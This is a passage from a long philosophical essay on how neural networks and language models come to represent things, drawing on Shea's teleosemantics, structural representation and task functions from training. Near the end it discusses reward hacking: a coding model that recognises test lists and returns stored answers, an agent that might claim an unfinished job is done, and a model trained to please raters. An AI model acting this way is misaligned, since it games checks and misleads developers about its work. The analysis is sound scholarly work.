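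In an artificial network, the distance between two activation patterns clearly meets this requirement, while "leads to the same output" doesn't. But a theorist could always get around the requirement by listing the coordinates of every pair of patterns that the later layers respond to in the same way. Such a list is always possible because later layers respond differently to two patterns only because the patterns differ. Being on the list is then a relation that would hold whatever the later layers did. It can be excluded only on the grounds that the network isn't *systematically* sensitive to whether a pair is on the list, so the requirement depends heavily on a notion that Shea leaves to the philosophy of science.

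The independence of V also matters for the charge that the theory is circular. If an exploitable match were defined as one that a system can exploit, the term would not help explain what exploitation is. Shea replies that he defines exploitable matches by systematic sensitivity and significance, and that he states his condition for content in terms of explaining task functions, without mentioning exploitation. This seems to remove the circularity from the definitions.

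Another worry is that content is supposed to explain success, but success helps to fix the content. If the match consisted only of the reader's successful reactions, saying that a rat found the food because its map was accurate would add little to saying that it found the food. But co-activation, distance and the match between them all exist whether or not the rat succeeds on a given trip. A rat can fail with an accurate map because someone has blocked the path, or succeed by luck with a bad one.

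However, the match does not have to exist before the success it explains. Shea allows that feedback can create a match and the process that uses it at the same time, and he notes that this happens when training shapes a neural network's activation space. A rough match can contribute to some early successes, which then lead to changes that improve the match.

### What remains indeterminate

Real correspondences are rarely exact. A map is still useful if one town is slightly out of place, and Shea allows that an approximate correspondence can explain success. But this admits many more candidate correspondences. Delays between place cells could stand for distances on a continuum of different scales, each of which fits the actual distances to some degree.

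For each candidate, he proposes to look at the occasions that helped to establish the behaviour, compare the distance that the candidate assigns with the actual distance, and add up the results, perhaps giving more weight to some occasions. One simple version of the measure is

E(I) = Σₖ wₖ |dₖ − I(tₖ)|,

where tₖ is the delay on occasion k, I(tₖ) is the distance that the candidate assigns to this delay, dₖ is the actual distance and wₖ is the weight. The table applies it to the distances in the route example, with one occasion for each delay and equal weights of one.

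| Delay | Actual distance | Scale A: 0.50 cm per ms | Scale B: 0.53 cm per ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 5 cm | 5.0 cm | 5.3 cm |
| 20 ms | 10 cm | 10.0 cm | 10.6 cm |
| 30 ms | 16 cm | 15.0 cm | 15.9 cm |
| Total error | | 1.0 cm | 1.0 cm |

Scale A is exact for two of the delays, and scale B is fairly close for all three. Shea accepts that the theory may leave several equally explanatory scales, in which case the content is indeterminate between them. The scale with the closest fit does not automatically give the content, because he wants the degree of fit to reflect how successful the behaviour actually was. Fit is also a secondary consideration, which helps to choose between scales of distance but cannot make light intensity the target.

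Candidate contents also differ in precision. A delay might stand for 22.4 cm or just for "quite far away". Shea's rough test is how much a more or less accurate match would affect the chance of success, and this test counts against the vaguer content.

The measure of fit excludes a scale that doubles every distance, but the rat's choice of route gives no reason to exclude it. A planner that only compares totals would pick the same route if it represented every distance as twice as long, so relative distances explain the choice as well as absolute ones do. There would be more reason to prefer absolute distances if the animal also used the total to decide whether a trip was worth the effort.

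This fits the indeterminacy Shea accepts about the rat. The cells could represent absolute locations, locations relative to landmarks, or locations relative to one another, and the distances could also be absolute or relative. If several of these explain the rat's success equally well, his theory does not determine which is correct. He also leaves open whether the cells pick out places as names do or as "here" does, and whether that question makes sense for such a simple system.

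Some disagreements about the rat's map are empirical. *Organization and Structure in the Service of Systematicity*, a commentary on Shea's book, says that in his cognitive map, co-activation varies with both distance and direction. But Dabaghian and colleagues, in *Reconceiving the hippocampal map as a topological template*, argue that the hippocampal map is more like a subway map, which preserves the order of places and the connections between them. They recorded place cells while rats ran through a U-shaped maze whose arms could be straight or folded. Such recordings show what the cells respond to as a rat moves, but not which relation the rat uses to plan. If planning turned out to depend only on connections, Shea's conditions would favour the view that the map represents connections rather than distances.

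Shea does not regard the remaining indeterminacy as a defect, since he expects the contents of simple systems to be less determinate than those of human beliefs. He thinks a system with more interacting parts leaves fewer possible interpretations, because the contents of the parts have to fit together. One of his examples is a brain area that classifies a display of dots by colour. One state could mean that most of the dots are red, or that red covers most of the coloured area. Another state, which registers what the experimenters will reward, is ambiguous in the same way. Either reading explains the choices, but only if it applies to both states. The shifted contents in the calendar questions likewise work only as a pair.

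## Using relations between states or only the states themselves

Two robots could have the same ring of four states and reach their charger equally well, but use the ring differently. Suppose the charger is in the North room, and states a, b, c and d occur in the North, East, South and West rooms. One robot has a list of responses that tells it to drive clockwise for three rooms in state b, two in c and one in d. The other counts the steps round the ring from its current state to state a, and drives clockwise for that many rooms.

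Suppose we rewire the ring so that it runs a, c, b, d, but each state still occurs in its usual room. The robot with the list still gets home. The robot that counts sets off from the South room, counts three steps instead of two, and stops in the East room. Both robots use the states, but only the robot that counts uses a relation between them.

Artiga uses this kind of change as a test. It is evidence that the system uses a relation among its states if the system is more likely to succeed when that relation matches a relation in the world more closely, and less likely to succeed when the match is looser. The change must leave each state's own link to the world intact, because otherwise a failure might show only that the system uses the states themselves.

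### Five definitions

Artiga points out that philosophers mean different things by "using" a structural match. He sets out five definitions, each stricter than the last.

| Definition | What it requires | Case that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The match explains how the system uses its states to succeed | A cricket's on-off cell |
| 2 | The match explains how the system uses the states and the relation between them | Associative learning in bees |
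| 3 | Also, some component responds to the relation | Neural synchrony |
| 4 | Also, the system performs several mathematical operations on the states | Template matching |
| 5 | Also, the system can use the states offline, when current input is not driving them | The rat's place cells |

Some crickets can hear the ultrasound that hunting bats emit. Artiga imagines a cell that is on when there is ultrasound and off otherwise. We can easily find a relation between the two states, such as "fires 50 times as fast as", that matches a relation between ultrasound and ordinary noise, such as "has 20,000 times the frequency of". The match holds when each state occurs at the right time, and that timing also helps the cricket escape, so the cell meets the loosest definition.

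But suppose a drug raises the cell's firing rate when it is on from 50 to 100 times its rate when it is off. If each state still occurs when it should, the cricket escapes as often as before. Similarly, a photoreceptor's firing rate varies with the brightness of the light. A list of its firing rates, the brightness that goes with each, and their effects would explain how it works without mentioning any relation between the rates.

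Artiga also applies the test to the map of the retina in the visual cortex. The cells may be laid out this way only because short connections save energy. If so, moving some cells without changing their inputs and outputs would leave vision as good as before.

Associative learning passes the test. Bees learn to extend their tongues at an odour if sugar regularly follows it, and they learn to connect sugar with colours or odours more easily than with other kinds of stimulus. Artiga takes the strength of the connection between two of a bee's states to correspond to a causal link in the world. He imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink. Bees nearby learn to connect pink with nectar and do badly once the paint is gone, while bees that learned to connect yellow with nectar in a field of sunflowers still do well. The first group's state for pink still correlates with pink,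 but its connection to the state for nectar no longer matches anything useful.

A bee can learn in this way without any component that responds to the strength of the connection. Neural synchrony may involve such a component. When someone sees a yellow circle and a green square, different parts of the brain process colour and shape, so the brain has to track which colour goes with which shape. One hypothesis is that neurons fire in synchrony when the properties they represent belong to the same object, and that other neurons detect this synchrony.

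Kreiter and Singer recorded two cells in a macaque's visual system that responded to different places. The cells fired synchronously when one bar crossed both places, but not when two bars did. This shows that synchrony is correlated with belonging to one object, but not that the brain uses the synchrony.

On this hypothesis, synchrony always has the same meaning, so the brain has little to calculate with it. Template matching requires more calculation. An animal that finds food near a landmark can store a snapshot of the view from there. When it later sees the landmark from somewhere else, it compares the two views and moves to reduce the difference. Researchers disagree about how bees compute this difference, but in one model, bees average the landmark directions in each view and subtract one average from the other. The difference between the views represents the distance between two places,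 so this is a clear case of using a relation between states.

### Whether detectors already qualify

Philosophers often contrast structural representations with detectors such as thermostats, which many do not regard as clear cases of representation. Morgan (2014), Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020) and Facchin (2021) argued that detectors are structural representations too. If they are, finding a structural representation in a network may show little more than that the network's states respond to something.

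Maley's *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* discusses Nirshberg and Shapiro's example of a spring scale that stretches smoothly with weight. Suppose we replace the spring with one that moves in steps of one gram, then with one that moves in steps of two grams, and so on. Each scale still preserves the order of the weights, but more coarsely. The last scale jumps only once, at 100 kg, so it is an on-off detector. If none of the replacements destroyed the structural match, this detector is a structural representation.

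Maley replies that only some detectors are limiting cases of structural representations. Take the conveyor belt at a supermarket checkout, which stops when an item reaches the end. One kind of sensor could measure the distance to the nearest item and stop the belt when that distance is small enough. Another could stop the belt when an item breaks a beam of light across it. A finer version of the distance sensor could register degrees of distance, but on Maley's view an item either breaks the beam or does not, so only the distance sensor is a limiting case of a structural representation.

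This distinguishes the sensors by what they measure, but the belt uses both in the same way, since the motor only has to respond to "on" and "off". Both sensors therefore get the same result on Artiga's test as the cricket's cell. He thinks the critics are right about his loosest definition, but that defenders of structural representation usually have a stricter one in mind.

Facchin's argument in 2021 was about timing. If the sensor on a garage door is on at noon, off for an hour, and then on again, something was in the doorway at noon and again at one o'clock, but not in between. The sensor's changes match the changes in the doorway, and it could not be a detector if they didn't. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, still accepts this but withdraws his earlier claim that it makes detectors map-like. He distinguishes four things that philosophers call structural representations:

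- **Maps** are single vehicles whose parts are related in the same way as the parts of the target.
- **Simulations** are computations whose steps match changes in the target, as when a shop's program subtracts sales from stock.
- **Spaces** are ranges of states in the same order as the things they indicate, like the heights of the liquid in a thermometer.
- **Dynamics** are sequences of states that match the timing of events.

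All detectors qualify as models in the dynamics sense, and graded detectors also qualify as spaces, but no detector is a map or a simulation. The weekday ring in Llama seems to be a space, because its seven points come from different sentences and no single activation contains the whole ring.

Artiga also doubts that any of the definitions picks out a single scientific kind. The looser definitions cover detectors, or pairs of connected detectors. The stricter ones combine features that need not occur together. For example, an animal's daily clock detects the time of day, but it can also work offline, running for some days without outside input. Artiga suspects that the added features provide most of the explanation. A rat that plans a route can deal with places it is not in, and this ability alone might be why its map seems such a clear case of representation.

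These doubts are about what makes something a representation, and Artiga sets aside the question of what fixes its content. The cases that a theory of targets covers don't all have to form one kind, but anyone proposing such a theory does have to state which of these features it relies on. Shea's theory relies on a component that responds to the relation, and requires neither rich operations nor offline use.

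Maley thinks some of the confusion comes from not distinguishing representations from the computations that use them. A simple wind gauge represents wind speed by how fast it turns, and the Norden bombsight represented it by the angle of a dial. The bombsight then did a far more complicated calculation, with thousands of moving parts, but Maley sees no need to define its representation of wind speed differently. On this view, structural representation is the same as analog representation, in which one quantity rises or falls with another. Thermometers represent this way in one dimension, and photographs and maps in several.

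This account is simpler, but it would apparently exclude synchrony, because belonging to the same object doesn't come in degrees. It would include a thermometer even if nobody ever compared two readings. Maley accepts that such a match does not by itself establish that something is a representation, or what it represents. Mallory replies in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a medium can vary in more and more dimensions without any computation that uses them. He reserves "structural representation" for cases where computations act on the relations themselves.

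### What a readout and a dot product compute

We can write down the operations that later layers of a neural network apply. A linear readout, for example, multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a fixed weight and adds the results, so each calculation involves only one activation. With weights (2, −1), the readout of x = (3, 1) is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and the readout of y = (1, 2) is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0.

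A dot product multiplies the corresponding coordinates of two vectors and adds the results, so x · y = 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. The table shows what happens to the three numbers when the activations change.

| Activations | Readout of x | Readout of y | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = (3, 1), y = (1, 2) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both turned by 90 degrees: x = (−1, 3), y = (−2, 1) | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Only y reversed: x = (3, 1), y = (−1, −2) | 5 | 0 | −5 |

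Rotating both activations together changes the readouts but not the dot product. Reversing y makes the kind of change that Artiga's test requires, because it alters the dot product and leaves both readouts the same. If the readouts carried each state's link to the world, reversing y would not affect a component that used only the readouts, but it would make one that used the dot product go wrong.

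Transformers use dot products in the attention mechanism. A component called an attention head multiplies the current word's activation x by a learned matrix Q, and an earlier word's activation y by another learned matrix K. The score is

(Qx) · (Ky),

and the higher it is, the more the head takes from the earlier word. The matrices allow the head to respond to relations other than closeness. If Q leaves x unchanged and K swaps the coordinates of y, the score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. For a given x, the score is just a linear readout of y. But its weights depend on x, whereas the weights of an ordinary readout are the same for every input.

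### Whether attention makes the difference

Mallory argues that attention makes language models more powerful because it lets them use relations between activations. He contrasts transformers with recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and compress what they have read into a single activation, the hidden state. According to Mallory, such a network has no operation for computing relations between the activations for different words, so those relations cannot represent anything.

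Attention computes a score from two activations, but a head doesn't necessarily use an interesting relation between them. Suppose Q keeps only one feature of the current word and K keeps only one feature of the earlier word. The score is then the product of two separate readouts. Such a head might respond whenever the current word is a verb and the earlier one is a noun, regardless of which words they are. Even a head that compares two activations in detail might only detect an earlier copy of the same word. For the weekday ring to represent the order of the days through attention, some head's scores would have to depend on how far apart two days are on the ring, and that dependence would have to help the model succeed.

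The claim about recurrent networks seems too strong. If the hidden state keeps x in some of its coordinates and y in others, later units can compare them, because

x · y = ¼(|x + y|² − |x − y|²),

where |v|² is the sum of the squares of v's coordinates. With the original x and y, this gives ¼(25 − 5) = 5. Adding and subtracting are linear, and ordinary non-linear units can approximate squaring. Some recurrent networks also have gates that multiply one activation by another directly.

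However, a recurrent network must learn this comparison and fit everything it might need into a fixed-size hidden state. If compression discards the difference between two words, no later operation can recover it. A transformer keeps an activation for each word in its context and can compare the current one with all of them. This supports a weaker version of Mallory's claim, that attention makes many more relations easy to use.

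A system can also use a relation between two states without comparing them. The rat's place cells do this when they activate one another in sequence, and cells connected in this way form a recurrent network. A trained recurrent network might also plan by moving from one hidden state to the next. The relation to look for would then be "leads to".

### When a linear layer reads a single activation

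Much of the structure that researchers find in activation spaces, such as the arrangement of the seven weekday points, relates states that occur at different times. A linear layer reads these states one at a time, but what it can compute from them still depends on how they are arranged. Suppose three states stand for one, two and three items and lie at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line. A linear readout can recover all three numbers, but no linear readout can do so if the states for two and three items swap places.

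The swap doesn't meet the conditions of Artiga's test, although this looks like a relation that the layer uses. Moving a state changes what the layer computes from that state alone, and that change is enough to explain the failure. If a more flexible reader gave each state its old effect, the system would succeed again.

Shea gives a similar example, in which neurons' firing rates stand for numbers of items. A third neuron can fire at the sum of two other neurons' rates, so its own rate stands for the total. This works because higher rates stand for larger numbers, but nothing compares a neuron's rate with the other rates it might have had.

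The arrangement matters even less if later layers divide an activation space into ten regions and respond in the same way to every point within a region. Then only the point's region matters. Shea compares the regions to names, since the similarity of "Pam" to "Sam" has no bearing on whom they name. In a mixed case, each region might stand for a different individual, while one dimension running through all the regions stands for how dominant that individual is.

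A linear layer *can* use a relation between two states if one activation contains both. Suppose one coordinate gives the robot's position along a corridor in metres and another gives the charger's. With weights of −1 and 1, the readout is 5 when the robot is at 3 and the charger is at 8, and also when they are at 10 and 15. The readout depends only on the difference between the coordinates, which corresponds to the distance the robot has to travel.

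Shea might not agree. He says that the relation between the two input neurons in the adding circuit carries no content, because a causal description of the circuit mentions only their two firing rates and the resulting third rate. A subtracting circuit or an attention score could be described in the same way. Yet in his example of the two eyes, he treats the difference between two firing rates as a relation that the brain uses. So the line between using two states together and using the relation between them is less sharp than the clearest examples suggest.

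Counting all of a network's weights as stored states would mean that every readout uses a relation, because every linear layer has weights. Mallory does allow that weights can have content, and the last layer of a typical language model stores a vector for each word. The word's score is the dot product of that vector with the final activation, which resembles an animal comparing its current view with a snapshot. But the snapshot is different because it has its own link to the place where the animal found food. Even if the vector for "Monday" has a similar link to the word or the day, comparing an activation with it doesn't use the relation between Monday and Tuesday.

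If a downstream component uses only a relation between states, that use doesn't fully determine what each state represents, as with counting steps round the ring. The robot's calculated distance to the charger would be the same if the coordinates for the robot and the charger both stood for positions seven metres further along the corridor. A component that responds to the robot's position alone, perhaps by slowing the robot near a door, could rule out this shifted mapping.

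### Several matches at once

Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, argue that brains typically use several matches at once. One processing stream might classify activity in the visual cortex by shape, while another classifies the same activity by motion. In a neural network, a linear readout and an attention head can likewise depend on different features of the same activation. The network may therefore exploit a different match in each component.

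Their formal account starts with classifications, which sort particular items into types. For the robot, let f assign a type of activation to each room, and let g take each activation back to the occasion that produced it. The two classifications match if, for every activation s and room r,

g(s) is an occasion in room r if and only if s is of type f(r).

Mamak and Miłkowski then relax this condition so that it has to hold for only some activations and some rooms. They call the result structural similarity, but it doesn't involve relations between states. The scrambled bee code would satisfy it as well as the regular code does. The condition covers relations only if the items are themselves pairs or differences, as they are when Mamak and Miłkowski apply the account to a method that neuroscientists use to compare patterns of brain activity.

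A system that uses several matches can check one against another. If the robot had both a list and a ring to count round, and the list gave two rooms but the count gave three, at least one would be wrong. Mamak and Miłkowski think representation requires such a check. They doubt that an amphibian's "bug detector" represents anything if the animal registers no conflict when it swallows a dummy.

Requiring error detection seems too strict for a theory of targets. A rat's map could explain its successes and mistakes even if nothing in the rat detected errors in the map. But the point about multiple readers applies whether or not the system checks for errors. If researchers found an attention head that compared weekday states, they would still need to find out whether other components read the same states one at a time, and which components the model's answers depended on.

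## What counts as success for a trained network

Suppose researchers found that a language model's answers depended on a relation between its activations. To show that this relation helps the model succeed by matching the world, they would also need to know which answers count as successes. Shea measures success by a system's task functions, an idea he developed mainly for animals.

### Task functions in animals

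Task functions are outcomes that a system produces robustly, that is, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. A ball that just shakes itself would reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but Shea excludes this case because the shaking doesn't vary with the ball's circumstances. The outcome must also have a suitable history, which can take four forms.

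| Source | What happened in the past | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The outcome helped ancestors survive or reproduce | A frog catches a fly |
| Persistence | The outcome helped this organism stay alive | A bacterium swims away from harmful chemicals |
| Learning from feedback | The outcome reinforced the behaviour | A child claps, which makes a parent smile |
| Design | Someone built the system to produce the outcome | A robot finds a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up |

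Persistence can give rise to functions only in organisms. Otherwise a leaky gas hose would have the function of leaking if the gas poisoned everyone who came to fix it, because the leak would explain why the hose was still there and still leaking. A language model isn't an organism and has no biological ancestors, so its task functions would have to come from learning or design.

The frog example shows how history can pick out one outcome among several that occur together. In Shea's simplified version, each of a set of cells in the frog's eye makes the tongue dart to a particular place. The cells respond to anything small, black and moving, so the frog will also snap at a pellet on the end of a wire. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that if all the little black things in the frogs' past were flies, we cannot tell from natural selection whether the frog's job is to catch flies or little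 black things.

Shea replies that selection is a causal process. Past frogs survived because they swallowed something nutritious, and being small and black doesn't make a thing nutritious. A frog that swallows a pellet has therefore failed, even though its tongue did what its ancestors' tongues did. He also rejects "something that promotes fitness" as a description of the outcome, because it says that the behaviour was useful without explaining why. He accepts that there is no basis for choosing between "fly" and "flying nutritious object".

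### Predicting words and stating facts

A language model that only reads and writes text seems unlikely to have tasks that involve anything but text. Williams introduces the problem with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus listens in on an undersea telegraph cable between two islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then breaks into the line and answers one of the islanders. Its replies about coconuts may be sensible, but it has no way to connect the signals with coconuts.

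On Shea's theory, this lack of contact doesn't rule out representation. He discusses Paul Pietroski's imaginary kimus, animals that climb hills at dusk because the red of the sun attracts them. This keeps them away from snorfs, predators that hunt only in the valleys. Kimus cannot detect snorfs, but the behaviour survived because it helped them avoid snorfs. Shea concludes that if kimus are simple enough, they represent which direction is free of snorfs. A text-only model might likewise represent places it has never come across, provided its success depends on them.

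It is hard to say whether a language model's success depends on facts about the world, because we can describe what it does in two ways. When a model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", it has stated a fact about Poland and also produced a likely next word. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków. The model gets no further training, and most people go on writing "Warsaw" for a while because they haven't heard the news. "Warsaw" is now a failure if the model's task is to name the capital, but still a success if its task is to produce the likeliest next word.

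Williams looks to the model's training to choose between these descriptions, just as Shea looks to an animal's history. Language models begin with pre-training, in which they predict the next word, or part of a word, in existing texts. The measure of error is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that pre-training continued after the move to Kraków, on texts of which 95% still said "Warsaw" and 5% said "Kraków". If the model gave "Warsaw" a probability of *q* and "Kraków" the rest, its average error would be

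L(q) = −0.95 log q − 0.05 log(1 − q).

The average error is lowest when *q* is 0.95, at about 0.20 (using natural logarithms). A model that gave the true answer a probability of 0.95 would have an average error of about 2.85, and training would push it back towards "Warsaw". The capital's actual location affects the error only by influencing what people write.

Richer data wouldn't change this by itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, imagine implants that record everything millions of people perceive and do, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but the model's task would still be to predict what came next.

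Many models are trained further using human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores then serve as feedback for the language model. Developers may ask raters to prefer answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Williams argues that this training selects against false answers *because* they are false, whereas pre-training would select against them only when they were also improbable. A model trained on ratings can therefore acquire the task of giving true answers, and "Warsaw" would be a failure after the move.

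Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion. They call next-word prediction the model's proximate function, and say that training on ratings can add the ultimate function of making true statements. The model can have this function even if its statements are often false.

### What next-word prediction leaves open

Even if a model's only task is to produce likely text, it might do so by exploiting a match with the world. Williams describes a model that starts from the actual relations between countries and capitals and then adjusts its answer to suit the text. If the writer is bad at geography, the model would replace the true answer with a more probable one. Another model might rely directly on how often country and city names occur together, without any intermediate step that corresponds to the actual capitals.

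Both models would have the same task and might give the same answers. The move to Kraków wouldn't distinguish them either. The first model's internal arrangement would now be wrong about Poland, but it would still lead to "Warsaw", the most likely word. The false representation would lead to success because the people whose writing the model predicts are making the same mistake.

The task therefore determines how to score a model, but not which match produces the score. Williams proposes finding that out by altering the two matches separately and comparing the effects on success. The comparison could mislead if researchers used the wrong measure of success. For a model that has only been pre-trained, the right measure is whether its answers become more or less probable as continuations of the text, even if the answers are about geography.

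### What human ratings favour

Williams's argument is less secure for ratings than for pre-training. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and raters who haven't heard about Kraków will mark down the correct answer. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that further training redirects their representations towards human beliefs rather than the world.

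The comparison with the frog supports this objection. Pellets don't nourish frogs, so catching them could never have helped to preserve the behaviour, but a false answer that convinces a rater earns as much reward as a true one. The model is more like the child who learns to clap. On Shea's account, the function of the clapping is to make the parent smile. By analogy, the model's function would be to please raters or, more strictly, to get a high score from the reward model.

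Raters' beliefs are mostly true because they respond to how things are, so the facts help to explain which answers training favoured. But the same is true of the people who wrote the pre-training texts. If that were enough to give a model the function of stating facts, next-word prediction would do so too, and the contrast between the two stages would largely disappear. Ratings differ because raters are instructed to prefer honest answers, but that instruction reflects the developer's aims, so it better supports a function based on design than one based on feedback.

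Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to the whole approach, arguing that teleosemantics loses its explanatory force when we apply it to systems that training selects for producing adequate language. The theory became credible as an account of animals without language, whose functions, such as feeding and fleeing, already involve the world. Cojocariu's objection is serious if we rely on ratings alone, but weaker if feedback depends on something other than whether people like the text.

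Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a prompt can also temporarily give a model a function. For example, a user might list some colour words with their red, green and blue values, then ask for the values of another colour. Success depends on what that colour is actually like. The model's weights don't change, but Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as learning, partly because other researchers have found that it works like a form of gradient descent, the method that adjusts weights in training.

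But the prompt gives the model examples to follow, not feedback on its own attempts. Shea says that when someone picks up a behaviour just by watching others, feedback-based learning hasn't stabilised it. So the standard of success in the colour task seems to come more from the user's request than from learning.

### Checked answers and real effects

Coelho Mollo and Millière have since noted that language models' abilities now depend more on training after the first stage, and that models now often work with software tools. Much of this later training no longer relies on people judging each answer. In reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

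If the task is to write a proof that a computer can check, the proof earns a reward for being valid, whether or not anyone believes it, assuming the checker works properly. If the task is to write code, the checker can run it, and a program that looks convincing but crashes earns nothing. The feedback then depends on how the program behaves and not just on how its text reads. The case that the network's function goes beyond producing plausible text is therefore much stronger here than it is with ratings.

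Questions about capitals are different, because the checker compares the model's answer with a key that somebody wrote. A key written before Poland moved its capital would have the same effect as raters who hadn't heard about the move.

| Standard of success after the move | "Warsaw" | "Kraków" |
|---|---|---|
| The likeliest next word | Success | Failure |
| The answer that uninformed raters believe | Success | Failure |
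| The answer in an old key | Success | Failure |
| The true answer | Failure | Success |

Developers also train models as agents, which act through software over many steps. Suppose an agent has to move all of March's invoices into one folder, and its reward depends on a check of the folder afterwards. If any are missing, the agent doesn't earn the reward, even if it reports that the job is done. A match between the agent's internal states and the arrangement of folders could then help explain its success, much as the rat's map helps explain the rat's.

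Williams is interested in models limited to text, so he sets aside systems such as SayCan, which combined a language model with a robot and could respond to a spilled drink by finding a sponge and wiping up. He regards a model that acts in a web browser as an intermediate case.

Feedback from actions doesn't always involve the part of the world one might expect. An agent might learn to book flights on a copy of an airline's website and get its reward when the right entry appears in the copy's database. Its training would support the claim that its task is to create that entry. Since nobody would have flown during training, only the developer's intentions could make its task getting people onto planes.

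Because these kinds of training usually come after pre-training, one model can have several task functions. An arrangement of activations might first develop because it helps to predict text, and then survive further training because it helps the model solve problems. Both facts would help explain why the network has it. Different matches could then explain its success at the two tasks, so its target might depend on which success we want to explain.

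### When reward and the developer's aim come apart

Suppose a developer wants a model to write code that sorts any list, but rewards it whenever its code passes three tests. The model might learn to write code that recognises the three test lists and returns stored answers. This code would count as a success under the reward, even though it doesn't sort any list as the developer wanted.

Shea discusses a similar case, a rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of its brain. The stimulation doesn't help the rat survive or reproduce, but it reinforces the behaviour, so the rat acquires a new task function. Shea thinks representation explains less in such marginal cases than when learning, selection and survival all favour the same outcome. But he still counts these cases as genuine, and allows a system to have conflicting task functions.

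For the coding model, passing the tests would be a task function based on learning. Sorting could be another, based on design. However, the designer's intention isn't enough, because Shea also requires the system to produce the outcome robustly. If the model usually writes code that sorts, and stores answers only when it can see the tests, it can have the task of sorting and sometimes fail at it. If it had only ever stored answers, sorting would not be one of its task functions, so code that didn't sort would disappoint the developer but would not count as a failure in Shea's sense.

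The standard of success also affects what researchers should conclude about the model's internal states. Suppose one of its activations matches the tests' expected answers, and later layers use that match to produce the stored answers. A researcher who thinks the task is sorting might see the activation as a faulty representation of the lists, but if the task is to pass the tests, it may be an accurate representation of the tests.

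### Standards that don't depend on training

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, avoids many of these questions by letting researchers choose the task. On this account, an activation pattern represents a property only if the system uses the pattern's information about that property to perform the task. Researchers can test this by changing the activation and checking whether performance drops on a measure they have selected.

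This approach is sensible for an experiment on one well-defined task, but it makes the answer in the Warsaw case depend on whether the researcher chose naming capitals or predicting words as the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts this dependence for Harding's practical purposes but argues that a general account of representation should avoid it. Williams also wants a task that doesn't depend on how the researcher interprets the system, so he turns to training.

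*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) bases an AI system's function on people's purposes instead of its training. A system has what the paper calls a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict text. The function of a part of the network is whatever it does that contributes to answering those questions.

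Engineers can give a function to part of a network without knowing anything about that part. Roman concrete is a similar case. It lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know these structures existed, but they wanted the concrete to withstand the sea, so on this account forming the structures was a function of the minerals.

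The main argument for deployment functions is that researchers usually study networks to predict and fix failures in the jobs we now give them, and those jobs may differ from what training favoured. If Poland moved its capital and someone asked a chatbot for the current one, "Warsaw" would be a failure, however the chatbot was trained.

But a novelist might use the same chatbot to write a story set before the move, and then "Warsaw" would be right. If success conditions help fix content, the same activations might represent different things for different users, which brings back the problem with stipulated tasks. Deployment functions also rely on intentions that are already about Poland, so they can't explain how anything comes to be about Poland. Shea sets design functions aside for this reason when he tries to explain where content ultimately comes from. Someone who only wants to explain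 how a chatbot does its job can accept this limitation.

Some theories of biological function are forward-looking. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed an account based on an organism's propensity to succeed under natural selection, and Paul Griffiths later proposed that a function is an effect that will contribute to an organism's reproduction. The corresponding idea for networks would be that an output is a success if further training would reinforce it.

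Shea objects that almost any effect would be beneficial in some circumstances, so forward-looking accounts allow too many functions. This seems less of a problem for a network with a fixed reward function, which specifies which outputs would earn a reward. He also objects that future benefits can't explain why a system behaves as it does now. That still applies to networks, because rewards a model hasn't yet received can't have shaped its current weights.

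### Systems with no history

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to create an exact physical duplicate of a human. If content depends on history, this "Swampman" has no thoughts about anything at first, even though he behaves like an ordinary person. Likewise, a random number generator could in principle produce the exact weights of a trained language model. The two networks would give the same answers, and every probe and intervention would give the same results on both. But if success depends on training, only the trained network could succeed at anything.

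An ordinary copy of a trained model isn't in this position, because it has its weights as a result of the original's training.

Millikan replies that humans are a historical kind, united by descent, so generalisations about humans would apply to Swampman only by accident. Shea finds this incomplete because a generalisation about how humans fall off cliffs would apply to Swampman perfectly well. We still need a reason to think that content depends on history when falling doesn't. David Papineau argues instead that the historical theory is a scientific discovery about what our everyday notion of content refers to. If so, our intuitions about imaginary cases are weaker evidence.

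Shea replies that without history there is no success for content to explain. He imagines two systems that come into existence by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches slightly to one side, so that objects glance off the edge of its hand. Both outcomes are robust, and nothing makes one right and the other wrong. If a random change then turned Catcher into a second Misser, we couldn't say whether it was failing at its old task or succeeding at a new one. By contrast, a guided missile that always lands a kilometre north of its target is failing, because someone designed it to hit the target.

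The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* considers a compromise in which we may describe Swampman's thoughts *as if* something had optimised them to match the world. It accepts that this could be useful, but points out that the thoughts would then no longer get their content from history.

Shea softens the conclusion by arguing that a system without a history would soon acquire one. After some feedback from its environment, Catcher would have the task of catching things, and a change that made it miss would count as damage. Landau and Keren find this encouraging for language models, because it means the models could have content despite having no evolutionary history.

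This doesn't give the randomly generated network a task function if its weights stay fixed. It can't learn from feedback, and Shea's definition restricts persistence to organisms, so it could run for years without acquiring a task function from either source. But Shea allows people to give a system functions by co-opting it, and on the deployment account, using it would be enough. If a company adopted the network to answer questions, the network could succeed or fail at answering them, even though training had never shaped its weights.

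## How an intervention selects one mapping among several

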